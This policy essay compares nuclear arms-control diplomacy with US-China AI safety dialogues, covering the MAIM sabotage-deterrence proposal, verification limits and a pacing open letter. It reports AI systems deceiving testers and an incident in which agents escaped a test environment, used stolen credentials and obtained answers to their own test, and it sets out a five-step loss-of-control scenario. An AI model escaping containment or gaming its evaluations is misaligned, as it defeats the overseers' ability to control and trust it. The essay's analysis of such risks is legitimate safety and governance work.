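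*Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (Chehadé, 2024) later proposed a much smaller meeting of no more than two dozen scientists, protected from commercial and political pressure. Companies would adopt the scientists' framework voluntarily, and governments would enforce it only where necessary. Pugwash never had such protection from political pressure, because the Soviet leadership approved and instructed the Soviet delegates.

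Pugwash held a consultation on AI in Rome in July 2026. Its report, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), says arms control offers useful lessons, but its models do not transfer directly to AI, which is general-purpose and developed largely by private companies. The report favours several layers of rules on dangerous uses of AI, especially military ones, over regulating all AI development. Over the next three days Pugwash helped run an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts, who went further. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that they wanted to prevent AI systems from fully automating their own improvement unless people could monitor and stop them.

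### A danger that scientists still dispute

At Udaipur, Millionshchikov already knew that a nuclear warhead could destroy a city. The United States had destroyed two cities in 1945, and hundreds of tests had since allowed physicists to calculate the effects. American and Soviet scientists disagreed about how interceptors would perform and how rivals would respond to them.

AI scientists disagree about whether the worst danger exists. Systems have deceived their testers and broken out of test environments, but people have so far been able to regain control. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has long called fears of human extinction exaggerated. According to the Improve the News Foundation's summary, sceptics argue that the case for catastrophe depends on a series of premises that real systems have already disproved. They also argue that a pause would be dangerous,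 because people learn to defend against misuse by working with capable systems, and that it makes no sense to regulate systems nobody has built.

The point about stacked premises has some merit. A permanent loss of human control might require five steps: developers build AI systems far more capable than humans, the systems have aims their developers did not intend, testers miss this, the systems escape, and people fail to stop them. If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all five is about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 33%. Two scientists who differ moderately about each step can therefore differ tenfold about the overall probability.

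But even 3% would be a very high probability for a disaster on that scale, and governments take expensive precautions against much less likely accidents. The claim that real systems have disproved the premises is also hard to defend after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models, without their developers intending it, left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to get the answers to their own test.

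The last step did not happen, because Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that an open-source Chinese model helped with this, which supports the sceptics' view that defenders need capable systems too. The incident is therefore weak evidence that people could not stop a more capable AI system, though it is good evidence that AI systems can escape.

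Scientists who want precautions reply that waiting for proof is risky. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described this dilemma, in which policymakers need evidence but it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is a reasonable argument for preparing early, but it cannot show how much a government should give up now, since people could use it against almost any new technology.

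Disagreement among AI scientists about the danger makes it easier for governments to ignore them. In 1969 Nixon's White House had to search for scientists who would defend Safeguard, but a government that wants to race on AI can find eminent scientists who think the danger is remote. Even people who accept the danger may mean different things by it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) cites the researcher Zilan Qian, who observed that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways.

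### Deterrence by sabotage

A Soviet leader who considered a first strike had to expect American retaliation. The threat of retaliation cannot prevent most of the harms that AI scientists warn about, because a malfunctioning AI system or a lone terrorist has no cities to lose. The threat also does little to stop a state from building a dangerous system.

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who later signed the Shanghai statement, proposed a form of deterrence for AI with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state seemed close to dominating others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each state would expect this and hold back.

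MAIM reverses an important part of nuclear strategy. Schelling and Halperin wanted both sides' missiles to be safe from attack, whereas MAIM works only if each side's AI projects remain exposed. The proposal includes building data centres in remote areas, where a rival could strike them without killing civilians. Protecting data centres well would weaken deterrence, much as missile defences would. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

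According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable standoff requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the two sides probably could not see enough. An intelligence agency might mistake a large purchase of chips for a race to superintelligence, or miss a new algorithm that mattered more.

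In a hypothetical case, an agency thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is close to a breakthrough. Its warning system detects 80% of real breakthroughs but also raises an alarm in 10% of the cases where there is none. About 70% of its alarms would therefore be false. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually be wrong, but one that waited might lose everything it feared losing. Its rival would know this and might attack first.

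In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely with or without the proposal, and stabilising measures could turn them into a workable deterrent. That is a good answer to critics who think the proposal creates the threats, but it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. Scientists from both countries could help by agreeing on which projects are truly threatening, though describing their laboratories in detail might also help the other side choose targets.

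### The value of what governments would give up

Taxpayers paid for all of missile defence, including what its contractors earned, while AI companies earn money from customers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400% in a year, and forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies.

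Strict limits on AI would therefore be more like the failed ban on multiple warheads than the successful limits on missile defence. AI, like multiple warheads, already works, and its owners want to keep it. As in the worked example at the start, a large enough prize can make it better to build despite a shared loss.

Countries without leading AI companies also want the benefits of AI. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI in July 2026, the organisers asked governments and other groups for their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

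The commercial value of AI also gives governments something to bargain over. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024 wanted the United States to lift its export controls, and argues against any "chips for safety" deal. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want to keep export controls out of the safety talks. Excluding them would prevent one dispute from taking over the agenda. But the Soviet government insisted on discussing offensive and defensive weapons together, and eventually got agreements on both. If a dialogue leaves out the subject that one side cares about most, that side has less reason to offer anything.

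Commercial interests can favour caution. A company whose system shut down a hospital would lose customers and face lawsuits. Narrow rules also cost companies less. For example, the military limits in Pugwash's workshop report would not affect most of their revenue. Limits on how capable a model may be are the hardest proposals to reconcile with commercial interests, because customers pay for capability.

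### Companies and their employees

Wiesner, York and Ruina had learned about missile defence by working for the government. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in AI, because companies, universities and specialist groups have much of the knowledge while governments have the authority to act on it. Company leaders therefore speak about policy as both experts and interested parties. Two heads of AI companies, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, co-wrote *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023) with Cuéllar and other colleagues. In June 2026 France invited AI executives to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7 countries.

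Employees have also begun to make public statements of their own. On 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A saved copy of the list shows 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026), and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories include Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories of an open letter by frontier lab employees warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could develop faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In the letter, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they explain that competition discourages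 each company and each country from slowing down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If the signatories mean what they wrote, it is closer to a trust dilemma, because each company would slow down if it knew the others would too. A company that planned to race would also want its rivals to slow down, so the signatures don't show which dilemma the companies face. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed checks that would hold all of them to the same rules.

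These employees have leverage that most scientists at Pugwash lacked, because their companies would struggle to build new models without them. But their letter came from the staff of Western companies, so it could not show what Chinese developers would do. Treasury Secretary Bessent raised this objection in September, saying that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause."

There is some evidence that Chinese developers share the concern. Xiao notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, two leading Chinese companies, have publicly discussed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. That is much less than offering to slow down. In a dialogue, developers from both countries could say directly what they would accept and how they would want to check the other side, then report their answers to both governments.

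Chehadé's plan would probably exclude these people, because their income depends on AI. Independent scientists are more credible critics of the industry, but they may not know what the newest unreleased models can do. The Nobel assembly included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Inviting both company staff and independent scientists seems better than inviting only one group, provided everyone knows who pays each participant.

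### What a rival can see

Satellites can detect large data centres, as they could detect the radars of a missile defence system. But AI Frontiers argues that computing power is an unreliable guide to progress because developers also improve their algorithms, model designs and use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with a strong model that had cost much less than its American competitors.

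Improvements in algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on computing power. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could obey the limit and still train a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing power. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and might disagree each time about how far to lower it.

Inspectors could learn more inside a company, but with enough access to judge a model, they might also learn how to copy it. Spying has the same drawback. AI Frontiers adds that many laboratories are developing AI, at least a dozen of them in the United States. China's open models are easier to study because anyone can download them, but studying them reveals nothing about unreleased models.

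Governments can still make some agreements that they cannot verify. Pugwash's workshop report recommends early agreement that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from both governments exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with no negotiated limits. Each country would act for its own reasons, whatever the other did, so nobody would need to check compliance.

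This approach is realistic for security tests that each country wants anyway, but it would not be enough for a slowdown, which makes sense for each country only if its rival slows down too. The signatories of the July letter asked for the missing tools, and scientists could start developing them together before governments agree on any limit.

### How much time there is

Eight years passed between the proposal at Udaipur and the ABM Treaty. There may not be that much time for AI. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's estimate that the size of software task AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while methods for controlling them lag behind. More than two years separated the official AI talks of 2024 and 2026. At the panel's estimated rate, task size would have doubled four to seven times between those talks, growing 16- to 128-fold.

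Missile defence also gave governments more warning. Building a national system would have taken years, and leaders could change their minds during construction. If AI systems begin to design better successors by themselves, a dangerous change could come within months. The Center for American Progress argues that safety researchers need time more than anything else.

However, some steps have gone faster than they did in the 1960s. American and Chinese AI scientists signed a joint warning at their first meeting in 2023, whereas Millionshchikov rejected the American proposal when he first heard it. Chinese leaders also need less persuading that AI could be dangerous. In July 2026 Xi said that people must ensure AI is always under human control. The two governments are now slower to agree on what each would do about the danger and how the other could verify it.

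### Objections to the dialogues themselves

Critics and organisers have identified several ways the meetings could do harm. Participants may reveal how to build more powerful systems. Bethe and Garwin could explain how decoys defeat interceptors without describing the design of a warhead, but Guest and colleagues point out that AI safety and capabilities research are so intertwined that participants may find it hard to discuss one without the other. Guest and colleagues have also repeatedly seen people respond to warnings about powerful AI by wanting their own group to develop it faster.

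Organisers can set rules against sharing technical details, choose participants who will follow them, and keep the discussion conceptual. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from IAPS, which also published Guest and colleagues' guide, distinguishes the danger of spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems from that of revealing how advanced a country's systems already are. Its list of safer topics includes how each country regulates AI, how accidents might happen, where to draw red lines, and how to limit the spread of dangerous models. It also includes technical work that does little to make systems more powerful, such as ways to detect when a model is behaving abnormally.

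Testing is harder to discuss safely, because a good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain clues about how to make one. The signatories in London wanted every leading AI country to be able to run such tests, so governments may have to exchange some methods through official channels. Participants can still explain who should run tests and when, and IAPS also favours sharing technical details of tests for abilities that could help a system evade oversight.

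Another objection is that a government could use a dialogue to slow its rival down, by encouraging its own scientists to sign warnings while its companies carry on. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate, says that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the state's. Chinese commentators have a similar suspicion. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, China's state broadcaster asked whether the United States should investigate its own companies before asking China to restrict models.

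Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make sure participants know how little influence some of their counterparts have, so that nobody mistakes a scientist's promise for a government's. The safest proposals are those that would benefit a country even if its rival cheated. The Center for American Progress suggests that the United States could publish research on controlling AI whether or not China did the same, because safer Chinese models would also protect Americans. This approach doesn't work for a limit on capability that requires a country to give up an advantage, which needs verification.

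The third objection is that the wrong people attend. According to the China Focus essay, the American researchers in these dialogues work largely apart from the specialists who brief Congress on competition with China. The American agency that sets technical standards, for example, has no established way to use the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary in its work. The essay recommends liaisons with standards bodies, regular briefings, and hiring dialogue participants into government.

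Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people with varied views of the other country, including hawkish ones. The Soviet–American study group similarly included Brennan. But Guest and colleagues also advise against spending much time on military uses of AI, because that encourages participants to think about winning. Security specialists may see little reason to attend a meeting that avoids their subject. It would help to hold separate meetings, one for AI scientists to discuss accidents and another for military experts to discuss weapons, with a few people attending both.

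Even a well-designed meeting needs participants who feel safe attending. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and need to be able to talk without worrying that doing so will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, and would let some participants keep their names private. Anonymity protects a young researcher's career, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see who has paid for, attended or stayed away from the discussion.
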